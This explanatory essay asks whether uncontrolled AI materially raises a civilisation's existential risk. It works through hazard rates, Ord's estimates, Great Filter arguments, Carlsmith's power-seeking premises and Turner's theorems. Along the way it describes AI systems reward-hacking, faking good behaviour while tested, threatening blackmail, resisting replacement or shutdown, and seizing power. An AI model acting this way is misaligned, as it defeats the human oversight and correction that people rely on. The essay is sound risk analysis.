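# Does uncontrolled artificial intelligence change a planet's future risk? The case and its critics

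## What a planet's risk profile is, and what would count as changing it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human power over the future. Founders of computing, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, raised the worry, and recent progress in AI has revived it. Its strong form is that a civilisation that builds AI it cannot control takes on a danger far larger than those it already faced. Opponents reply that this is speculation about machines nobody has built. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, found that some researchers consider extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour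 in time.

Judging whether uncontrolled AI changes a planet's future risk requires a baseline. That baseline is the planet's risk profile, which is the probability of civilisation-ending events broken down by cause and period, such as the risk from asteroids or nuclear war this century. Earth is the only planet with a known civilisation, so all the available figures concern humans.

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate h stays the same from year to year, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n, and the cumulative risk is

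1 − (1 − h)^n

For small risks, this is close to n times h, but n times h overstates larger ones. A yearly hazard of 1%, for example, gives a 63% risk over a century, whereas n times h gives 100%. The inverse formula, h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), converts a risk P over n years into a yearly hazard.

### Catastrophe, misalignment and control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines three forms of existential catastrophe. Extinction means that no living human remains. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people live on, perhaps prosperously, but permanently lose any real influence over their civilisation's course. All three must be permanent, so a war that killed most of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

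An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. A system can be misaligned without being hostile. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that fit its training perfectly but wasn't the one the researchers intended.

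Uncontrolled AI is AI whose consequential actions people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop. Loss of control is the event or process that produces this condition. A misaligned system may remain well within control. One early chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and ruin him, which nobody had intended, but its developer could still change it or switch it off. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly, requiring also that there be no clear path to regaining it. This builds part of the permanence into the definition. It is better to treat loss of control and its permanence separately, since some critics accept that people might lose control of a powerful system and doubt only that the loss would last.

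### The natural baseline

The natural rate of human extinction can't be measured directly because humans have never gone extinct. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead used how long humans have survived to estimate a limit on the rate. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. With a constant yearly extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), the continuous version of the formula above. The chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million if μ is 1 in 14,000, and about one in ten if μ is 1 in 87,000. The record therefore all but rules out a yearly rate above 1 in 14,000 and makes one above 1 in 87,000 unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

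These numbers measure how badly a given rate fits the record. They are not the probability that the true rate is that high, which would also depend on prior beliefs. The rates are upper limits, and the true natural rate may be far lower.

A long survival record might reflect luck, because only a species that has survived long enough to do science can study its own past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this survivorship bias by adding a step, which they call observerhood, that humans must reach before they can study their past. They modelled its timing in four ways: as a single chance event, an event that grows more likely over time, a sequence of chance steps, and a fixed waiting time. With a single chance event, the bias is small, and the conservative ceiling rises only from 6.9 to 8.3 in 100,000 a year, however slow the step is.

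If the extinction rate were high, the few lineages that survived long enough to develop science would mostly be those that did so quickly, so they would look back on a short history. Suppose the extinction rate were 1 in 1,000 a year and developing science normally took a million years. The survivors would get there after about 1,000 years, whereas humans look back on a history of 200,000 years.

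The bound fails if observerhood takes a fixed time of almost 200,000 years, or if the rising-rate and multi-step models make early observers nearly impossible. Every observer would then see a long record of survival, however high the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because it requires near-certainty that no human group could have developed science much sooner. Art and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before the comparable change in Europe. This is suggestive but not decisive, though independent evidence also supports the bound. Fossil mammals went extinct at rates of up to about 1.8 per million species-years, and the fossil record holds some 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Both rates are well below the bound.

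A more serious limit is that the bound applies only to extinction, not to irreversible collapse. Seth Baum (2022) argues in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that 200,000 years of human survival provides little evidence about whether modern civilisation could collapse. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and the people now exposed to natural hazards live very differently from their ancestors.

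It also doesn't cover human-made hazards, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one in a thousand nuclear wars caused human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the conservative ceiling.

### Ord's estimates by cause

Estimates of man-made risk rest on judgement, since no long record exists. The philosopher Toby Ord, who published the natural bound with two co-authors, gave an unusually complete set of estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. *The case for reducing existential risks*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation Ord has ties to, reproduces them. The right-hand column below converts each per-century figure into a constant yearly rate.

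| Cause of existential catastrophe | Chance within 100 years | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| **All natural causes** | **1 in 10,000** | **1 in 1 million** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
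| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 2,950 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 1 in 950 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | 1 in 2,950 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 | 1 in 4,950 |
| **All causes** | **1 in 6** | **1 in 550** |

AI is the largest single entry in Ord's table, but how far it changes the risk profile depends on the comparison. Its risk is a thousand times the total for natural causes, and about thirty times the combined total for natural causes, nuclear war, climate change, environmental damage and ordinary pandemics. But it is only slightly larger than the total for everything else in the table, which is roughly 9% and comes mostly from engineered pandemics and from technologies that are speculative or not yet imagined. On Ord's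 figures, then, AI is "far larger than the dangers civilisation already faced" only if those other new technologies do not count as dangers already faced.

Ord meant the numbers to show the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a topic. He also noted that Ord does not say exactly what "unaligned artificial intelligence" includes. It might mean only systems that seize control, or it might also include a gradual handover of power, or malicious people using obedient systems, which would not be uncontrolled AI. 80,000 Hours warns that people who study existential risk tend to do so because they already think it important, so we should expect their estimates to run high. The philosopher Will MacAskill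 puts the risk of extinction this century at around 1%.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord argued that climate risk had gone down because the worst emissions path now looked unrealistic and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought nuclear risk had gone up. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI but no clear direction, and he gave no new numbers. One point he found reassuring was that language models were not inherently agents, unlike the game-playing systems that led AI when he wrote *The Precipice*. He expected that people would be able to turn them into agents, and developers have since done so routinely.

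### What "material" could mean

Putting the figures on one scale makes it possible to ask how large a change would matter.

| Risk | Per year | Per ten years | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, conservative ceiling (1 in 14,000) | 0.007% | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Natural extinction, probable ceiling (1 in 87,000) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 5% over a century | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10% over a century | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
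| 10% over a decade, if it continued | 1% | 10% | 65% |

If uncontrolled AI carries a 5% risk of existential catastrophe over a century, the yearly risk is about 0.05%. That is about seven times the conservative ceiling on natural extinction risk and about 45 times the probable one. If the risk is 10% within a single decade, the yearly rate is about 150 times the conservative ceiling. Because these are ceilings, the true multiples over the natural rate could be much higher. But part of the gap may come from differing definitions, because the ceilings count only extinction, while estimates for AI often include collapse and disempowerment.

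AI could reasonably be said to change a planet's risk materially if it adds more risk than the conservative ceiling on natural extinction, which is 0.7% over a century. A stricter test is whether AI adds more risk than all other causes combined, which is about 9% over a century on Ord's figures. The 5% example is well above the first threshold but below the second.

Where to set the threshold is a choice that can't be settled by arithmetic. The higher threshold also depends on the other figures in Ord's table, so it is only as reliable as they are. Someone who thinks his figures for engineered pandemics and unknown technologies are ten times too high would set it at about 1%, and the same 5% for AI would then exceed it.

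### A peak or a lasting rise

A yearly rate leaves out how long the danger lasts. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that on many worlds intelligent life might evolve, discover science and quickly acquire the means to destroy itself. Some civilisations would set limits and survive this "time of perils", while others would perish. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad turns the idea into a simple model. Risk stays high, at r per century, for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level. The chance of surviving all N centuries is (1 − r)^N. At 20% per century, a civilisation has about an even chance of surviving three perilous centuries and an 11% chance of surviving ten.

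The same risk in the first decade can therefore lead to very different long-term risks. If AI carries a 10% risk over ten years, and risk then falls back to the conservative upper limit for natural risk, the total risk for the century is a little under 11%. If the risk continues at the same yearly rate, the total is 65%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 38,000.

The shape of the risk over time depends on how people would lose control of AI. If the danger lies in the first few systems that outmatch their makers, and any civilisation that handles those well can handle their successors, the risk peaks and then falls. If every new developer could lose control in the same way, the risk stays high until someone can prevent that. Ord hopes humanity will reach what he calls existential security, in which it has reduced the risk and has institutions to keep it low. Thorstad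 thinks the risk probably won't fall this way, and their disagreement also affects how much prevention is worth.

### Three factors

The probability of an existential catastrophe from uncontrolled AI is a product:

P(people build highly capable AI) × P(it becomes uncontrolled, given that they build it) × P(the result is permanent, given that it is uncontrolled)

"The result is permanent" means that events end in one of the three forms of existential catastrophe. Three factors of about 37% each multiply to a total of 5%. If any one of them falls to 4%, the total drops to about half a percent, below the lower threshold for a material change. This is why critics who agree on little else can reach the same conclusion. The conditions in the formula matter because the factors are linked. More capable systems are probably harder to control and to recover from. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking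 AI divides much of the same ground into six premises.

Anyone who doubts that such systems can be built has to account for how fast agents have improved. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that agents could not operate autonomously for as long as loss of control would require. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluator METR, found that models were improving fast at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long human testers take to finish it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and that an update with much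 longer tasks found some abilities still growing exponentially. Progress is weaker where nobody can check success automatically. Newsroom America also reported that METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data from inside two leading companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

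Bengio and colleagues list two conditions for loss of control besides capability: the system must tend to use its abilities against human control, and people must deploy it where it has the access and permissions to do harm. Critics who expect good monitoring, cautious deployment or successful training doubt that both conditions will be met, so their argument can hold even if capability advances very rapidly.

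Permanence needs its own argument, which differs for each outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations are widely dispersed and live in varied circumstances, so anyone who argues that extinction would follow has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere. Disempowerment can leave everyone alive, but anyone who argues that it would be permanent has to explain why people could never take their authority back. A critic may accept that humans will one day lose control of a powerful system, and even that the damage will be enormous, but still reject the claim because they think humans would recover.

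## The silent galaxy: is AI the reason we see no other civilisations?

Earth is only one case, so one argument about uncontrolled AI is based on the fact that we see no other civilisations, which it treats as evidence about all other planets. If many civilisations arise and none lasts, whatever ends them probably threatens humans too, and AI is one possible cause.

Most accounts trace the puzzle to 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Milky Way has hundreds of billions of stars and is about ten billion years old, which leaves plenty of time for travel, yet nobody has found any sign of a visitor. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10 kg robotic probe moving at 1% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy's disc in about ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's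 age. Its kinetic energy would be about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station generates in half a day.

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Hanson (1998) turned this silence into an argument about the human future. He listed nine stages on the way from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present state, and an explosion of colonisation. No life around the roughly 10^21 stars in the observable universe seems to have completed the sequence, so at least one step must be far harder than it looks. Hanson calls the step or steps that stop almost everything the Great Filter. Humans have already been lucky if the filter lies behind us, but if it lies ahead, most civilisations at our stage fail. Hanson thinks finding aliens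 would be bad news because it would make a filter ahead of us more likely.

Hanson suspects that most of the filter is biological. Nine hard biological steps, the right star system and the avoidance of self-destruction make eleven steps. If each has a 1% chance, the chance of passing all eleven is one in 10^22. Life's quick appearance on Earth doesn't refute this, because looking only at successes hides how hard the steps were. Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks. The third lock normally takes an hour and the fifth takes 100 hours, but in the rare cases where all five open in time, each of these two takes about a quarter of an hour or less.

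### Garrett's 200-year civilisation

The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that we could detect now:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R* is the number of stars that form each year.
- fp is the fraction of stars with planets.
- ne is the number of habitable planets in each system that has planets.
- fl is the fraction of those on which life starts.
- fi is the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence.
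- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable.
- L is how many years a civilisation stays detectable.

The astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, uses AI to explain why L might be short. He assumes that every technical civilisation develops AI and then superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds its makers at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI can improve quickly because the work is mostly computation. Settling other planets is slower because energy and materials are limited and space is harsh. He thinks superintelligence could be a few decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or centuries. During that gap, a single disaster can end the whole civilisation. Rival groups might let AI make military decisions and accidentally start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence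 might find its makers a nuisance and release a lethal virus. Settlements elsewhere could survive and learn from the failure, though that is less certain if the superintelligence can also travel through space.

Garrett concludes that L is about 100 to 200 years. He takes the product of the three astronomical terms to be about 0.1 a year and the product of the next three to be about 0.1, which he calls highly optimistic. At these values, one new civilisation appears per century, so N is about 0.01 × L, or one to two. He also notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower for the second product. The right-hand column below shows the result if it is a million times smaller.

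| Lifetime L | N with Garrett's values | N if life and intelligence are a million times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 2 | 0.000002 |
| 10,000 years | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion years | 10 million | 10 |

N is proportional to L, but the biological terms matter just as much. With the values in the right-hand column, we would still expect to be alone even if civilisations lasted a million years.

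Garrett's figure for how long civilisations last is also an assumption, based on his guess about how long settlement takes. He then checks that the result fits the failure of radio searches to find anything, but that test is easy to pass. If civilisations lasted a million years, so that 10,000 existed now among 300 billion stars, a survey of 1,000 random stars would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of including one. Garrett says that present instruments cover too little of the sky to have much chance of detecting one.

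The absence of colonisation is stronger evidence, but it is hard to explain by AI on Garrett's own numbers. At one new civilisation per century, this galaxy alone would have produced 100 million over ten billion years. If AI had destroyed all but one in a million, a hundred would have been left to spread. Allowing a few billion years for the first ones to evolve hardly changes this. AI would have to destroy civilisations almost without exception, though their species and machines have nothing in common except roughly the same technical path.

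### A hostile AI should be visible

The forum essay *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") develops Hanson's passing remark that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". A machine that kills its makers for their resources has a reason to collect more resources elsewhere. It would replace the civilisation it destroyed and start expanding, so the sky should be no emptier. The essay concludes that two common beliefs are in tension, because the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less likely it is that expansionist AI is the main danger.

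Garrett accepts part of this, saying that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space travel. His explanation therefore needs the machines to perish as well. In a direct reply, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, agree that superintelligence could threaten humanity within a few centuries but find the implications for the filter "less clear-cut". They think it is more speculative whether such a machine would also endanger itself. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter is irrelevant to Fermi's question if it strikes after a civilisation has launched self-replicating probes, because the probes carry on.

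Expansionist machines could still exist if they move fast enough. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand, last, and visibly change the space they control. The model has three parameters: how often such civilisations arise, how fast they expand, and a power n that reflects the number of hard steps. The chance of completing the steps by time t grows as t^n, with n = 6 as the middle estimate. The paper sets the rate at which grabby civilisations arise by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin, and sets their speed using the fact that we see none.

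Slow expansion would leave enormous altered regions visible in our sky, so speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky badly. If expansion is fast, the colonists' light reaches a place only shortly before they do, so they already control almost everywhere they could be seen from. On this model, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and we might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

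This answers the visibility objection without rescuing Garrett's filter. We would see nothing because the nearest expanders are still far away, which requires them to be extremely rare, with each eventually holding at least 100,000 galaxies. In this model, Garrett's one or two civilisations would also require a very high ratio of quiet civilisations to grabby ones. Hanson and colleagues find that expecting even one quiet civilisation active in our galaxy now requires over ten million quiet ones for every grabby one, if the quiet ones last a million years. The ratio rises as lifetimes shorten, reaching about 50 billion at 200 years, or a quarter of that if grabby civilisations expand at half the speed of light. Both figures are much higher than the 100 million above because expanders from other galaxies could have reached us too.

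### What can be said for Garrett

His best reply is that AI could destroy its makers and then fail. In the nuclear war scenario, AI still depends on people for electricity, parts and repairs, so neither survives. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, imagines a slower ending in which populations shrink and machines take over the work but remain tools, and they stop when their owners die out.

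The AI could also survive and stay at home. Ivliev describes a 2026 proposal by Sergey Popov that rational machines would see no point in expanding across the galaxy, because the main motives for doing so are prestige and romance. A participant in a forum discussion, *the dark planet why the fermi paradox survives critique*, suggests that a machine might prefer to explore "inner space" by running simulations locally. Ivliev argues that rationality would instead lead some civilisations to send probes, because once industry in space can extend itself, a few probes would take few resources and would guard against disaster at home. He expects them to be small and quiet, and Hanson had conceded that small colonies in the asteroid belt would be hard to detect.

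Failure is the more plausible of these replies. It requires AI to become deadly before it can keep itself running, and the technology might naturally develop in that order, whereas staying at home depends on every machine having similar preferences. Civilisations could end in different ways, but all 100 million must end, because a single exception with self-copying probes would have had ample time to fill the galaxy. This version of the argument supports the narrower worry that fallible AI, still unable to keep itself running, could help start a final war. It gives little support to the more common worry that a superintelligence would take over and endure.

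Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, has since offered a different explanation for the silence. He replaces L with the time during which our instruments could recognise a civilisation's technology:

τ = (1/α) × ln(Kmax/Kmin)

Here α is the rate of technological growth, and Kmin and Kmax are the lowest and highest levels of technology we can detect. If Kmax is a million times Kmin, the logarithm is about 14. A civilisation whose technology doubles every 100 years is then visible for about 2,000 years, and one whose technology doubles every five years for about 100. Putting 100 to 200 years into the Drake equation again gives one or two detectable civilisations. Garrett has used the same number for civilisations that die young, but here they may live for aeons, and he writes that the silence need not point to "rarity or self-destruction". *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) adds that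 the window shrinks to under about 20 years if technology doubles in less than a year, though giant structures and their waste heat could stay visible much longer.

### An empty galaxy without a filter ahead

The apparent absence of other civilisations may need no explanation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle comes from multiplying single best guesses as if they were certain. In their toy example, nine factors determine whether intelligence arises at a star, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it holds none is below 10^−43. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes low together.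 Using only the midpoints leaves out those cases.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a range of possible values for each term in the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. Most of the uncertainty is in how often life begins, where the distribution has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean of N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32 and there is a 52% chance that N is below one. The 50-order spread is a judgement, and a critic could reasonably call it too wide. Resampling other researchers' published estimates instead still gives a 30% chance that N is below one.

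Sandberg and colleagues also asked how an apparently empty sky should change our estimates of each term. The median for fl, the fraction of planets where life starts, falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on which observations they use. The median for L, the length of time a civilisation stays detectable, falls by a factor of about two at most. Because the least certain estimates change most, they call the silence "only very weak evidence" about whether humans will soon go extinct. This result would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the steps humanity has already passed to less than seven orders of magnitude.

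Even if the filter lies ahead, there is no particular reason to think it is AI. Wilman and colleagues note that nuclear war, pandemics or a combination of threats could have much the same effect. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a million potential culprits, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilisation, which gives a yearly hazard of 0.1%. At that rate, half of all civilisations are gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10^24 is still communicating after 56,000. A plague also fits the silence better than a hostile superintelligence does, because it leaves behind no machines that could colonise the galaxy.

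### How far to move an estimate for Earth

A rough calculation shows how much the silence should raise our estimate of Earth's risk from AI. Suppose you give a 1% prior chance to the idea that AI destroys practically every civilisation and leaves nothing visible, and that otherwise you put Earth's risk at 10%. Your overall estimate is 10.9%. Suppose also that there is an even chance that civilisations are too rare for us to see any, and that we would certainly see them if they were common and AI did not destroy practically all of them. Observing silence then raises the probability that AI destroys practically every civilisation from 1% to about 2%, and the estimate for Earth to 11.8%.

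The answer depends heavily on the probability that civilisations are rare. If that probability were only 5%, the same silence would raise the 1% to 17% and the estimate for Earth to 25%. This is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Wilman and colleagues recall, hoped that Mars would turn out to be lifeless. Life that had started there independently would make an early filter less likely.

The self-indication assumption, a disputed rule of reasoning, gives extra weight to hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. It therefore favours a universe full of civilisations at our stage and, as Hanson and colleagues note, a high ratio of quiet civilisations to grabby ones. Someone who accepts the assumption should worry more about a filter ahead of us, though mainly one that leaves nothing behind that could spread.

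The silence isn't reassuring about expansionist AI either. A civilisation that kept control of its machines and prospered might also spread across the galaxy, so an empty sky is as much evidence against that outcome as against hostile machines. Adjusting the estimate of Earth's risk by about a percentage point seems reasonable, though the right adjustment could easily be zero. In 2020, Ord, who co-wrote the 2018 analysis, still put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, so his concern evidently didn't depend on the silence.

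## The six-step argument that power-seeking AI could end human control

Our failure to detect alien civilizations is such weak evidence about AI risk that an estimate for Earth has to rest on how people are likely to build AI systems and how those systems are likely to behave. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made an unusually explicit estimate. He split the worry into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070.

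His argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is good enough to predict what would happen if they gained more computing power or stopped people from switching them off. AlphaGo, which plays Go by planning ahead, doesn't qualify because its model covers only the board. A system could qualify without being superintelligent, since it would need to be very good at only a few things.

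### The premises and the multiplication

Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%. Carlsmith leaned on the forecasts available in 2021. One model, which compared AI's computing needs with those of the human brain, put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 above 65%. Experts in a 2017 survey gave a median above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording, for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066.

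2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%. Running a company or a research programme means choosing actions by their likely results, so a system that can't plan would be much less useful. Planning might also emerge in training without anyone aiming for it. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of narrow systems might do the same work. He noted that people have a poor record of guessing which human abilities a task requires.

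3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%. Developers can often reward only a stand-in for what they want. One system that earned points for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure might not help, because training selects for good behaviour whatever the motive behind it. A capable system might also behave well only while people are testing it. Carlsmith stayed below 50% because a system needs to behave well only in the situations it actually meets, and penalising visible power-seeking during training might go a long way.

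4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%. Carlsmith compares them to a new breed of chimpanzees, cleverer than humans, that could design vaccines and win elections for their users but would seize power given the chance. Somebody would use them, and more cautious rivals would fall behind. Against this, he expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings.

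5. The power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity: 40%. A trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from the end of human control. People have also held back from some technologies, such as human cloning. But a world that had already failed to prevent damage on this scale would probably still lack a technical solution, and competition would make caution expensive.

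6. This will be an existential catastrophe: 95%. The other 5% leaves room for a future that turns out well without humans in charge. If permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe by definition, this step is certain and the total rises slightly, to 5.4%.

The multiplication is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Spread evenly over the 49 years to 2070, 5% is about 0.1% a year, roughly 15 times the conservative upper limit on the risk of natural extinction. Low and high probabilities for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The researcher Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he entered his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he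 later thought should be nearer 4%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, double his estimate of 13 months earlier, in a short note without a reason or new figures for the premises. Treating the first two premises, on timing and incentives, as certain would bring the product to 9.9%, so a change of mind about them could explain most of the rise, but other changes could too. Carlsmith wrote in a later essay that a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone at 5% should see at most an even chance of ever reaching 10%.

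### Why many goals make power useful

The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give reason to seek the same means. An agent with almost any goal will tend to do better if it keeps running, keeps that goal, and gains knowledge, technology and resources.

Carlsmith's example is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, so neither team had a direct incentive to touch the objects. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out of their room. The seekers then learned to move a ramp to get in anyway, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. Controlling the objects helped both teams, although they had opposite goals.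 However, the simulated world was very simple, and the experimenters were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

A misaligned system does not necessarily seek power. Carlsmith imagines one that manages an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should serve. That could do serious harm, but people could correct the problem. The system would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to replace it.

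One objection is that most humans don't pursue power relentlessly. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how much effort it takes. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A system with abilities far beyond ours might find gaining power about as easy as crossing the street.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power is useful but argues that little follows from this. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Carlsmith's conclusion requires a much stronger claim, that AI systems are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Some misalignment is to be expected, but it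 could be as minor as a system caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Carlsmith's conclusion needs an argument that misalignment is likely to be severe enough for a system to accept the end of human control in pursuit of its goals.

Thorstad thinks the known cases of badly learned goals fall far short of this, and many involve very simple systems. He also thinks language models understand people too well to make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he called far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

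Carlsmith's report already contains a reply. He expects capable systems to understand what people want, and he worries about whether they will pursue it for its own sake. A system that was only pretending to care about what people want would have given the same answer. To pretend selectively, it would need to know that it was an AI system and whether it was in training or in use, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a separate precondition. Thorstad's test is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that follows instructions so literally that the result is disastrous, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do during a long task with real opportunities to gain power.

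### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. Their model, as Thorstad presents it, has a finite set of states. An agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on where it is, and a factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state s is how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

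Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best possible policy from s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average. Subtracting R(s) keeps a state from scoring higher just because being there is rewarding, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures open to an agent in state A include a relabelled copy of those open to it in state B, then A has at least as much power as B under most reward functions. Under some further conditions, moving to A is also at least as likely to be the best choice. "Most" here refers to a count over all the ways of shuffling any given assignment of rewards to states.

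A small example shows why shutdown does badly in this count. Suppose an agent that cares about the long run can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and settle in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. Shutting down is best in two of them, and entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had 99 states and all 100 states had different rewards, shutting down would be best in only 1% of the assignments.

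Developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so what it would do under shuffled rewards reveals little about its behaviour. The number of shuffled versions that favour power-seeking would matter if training could easily have produced them instead, but that needs separate evidence. Turner himself has since warned against using results about optimal policies to predict what training will produce.

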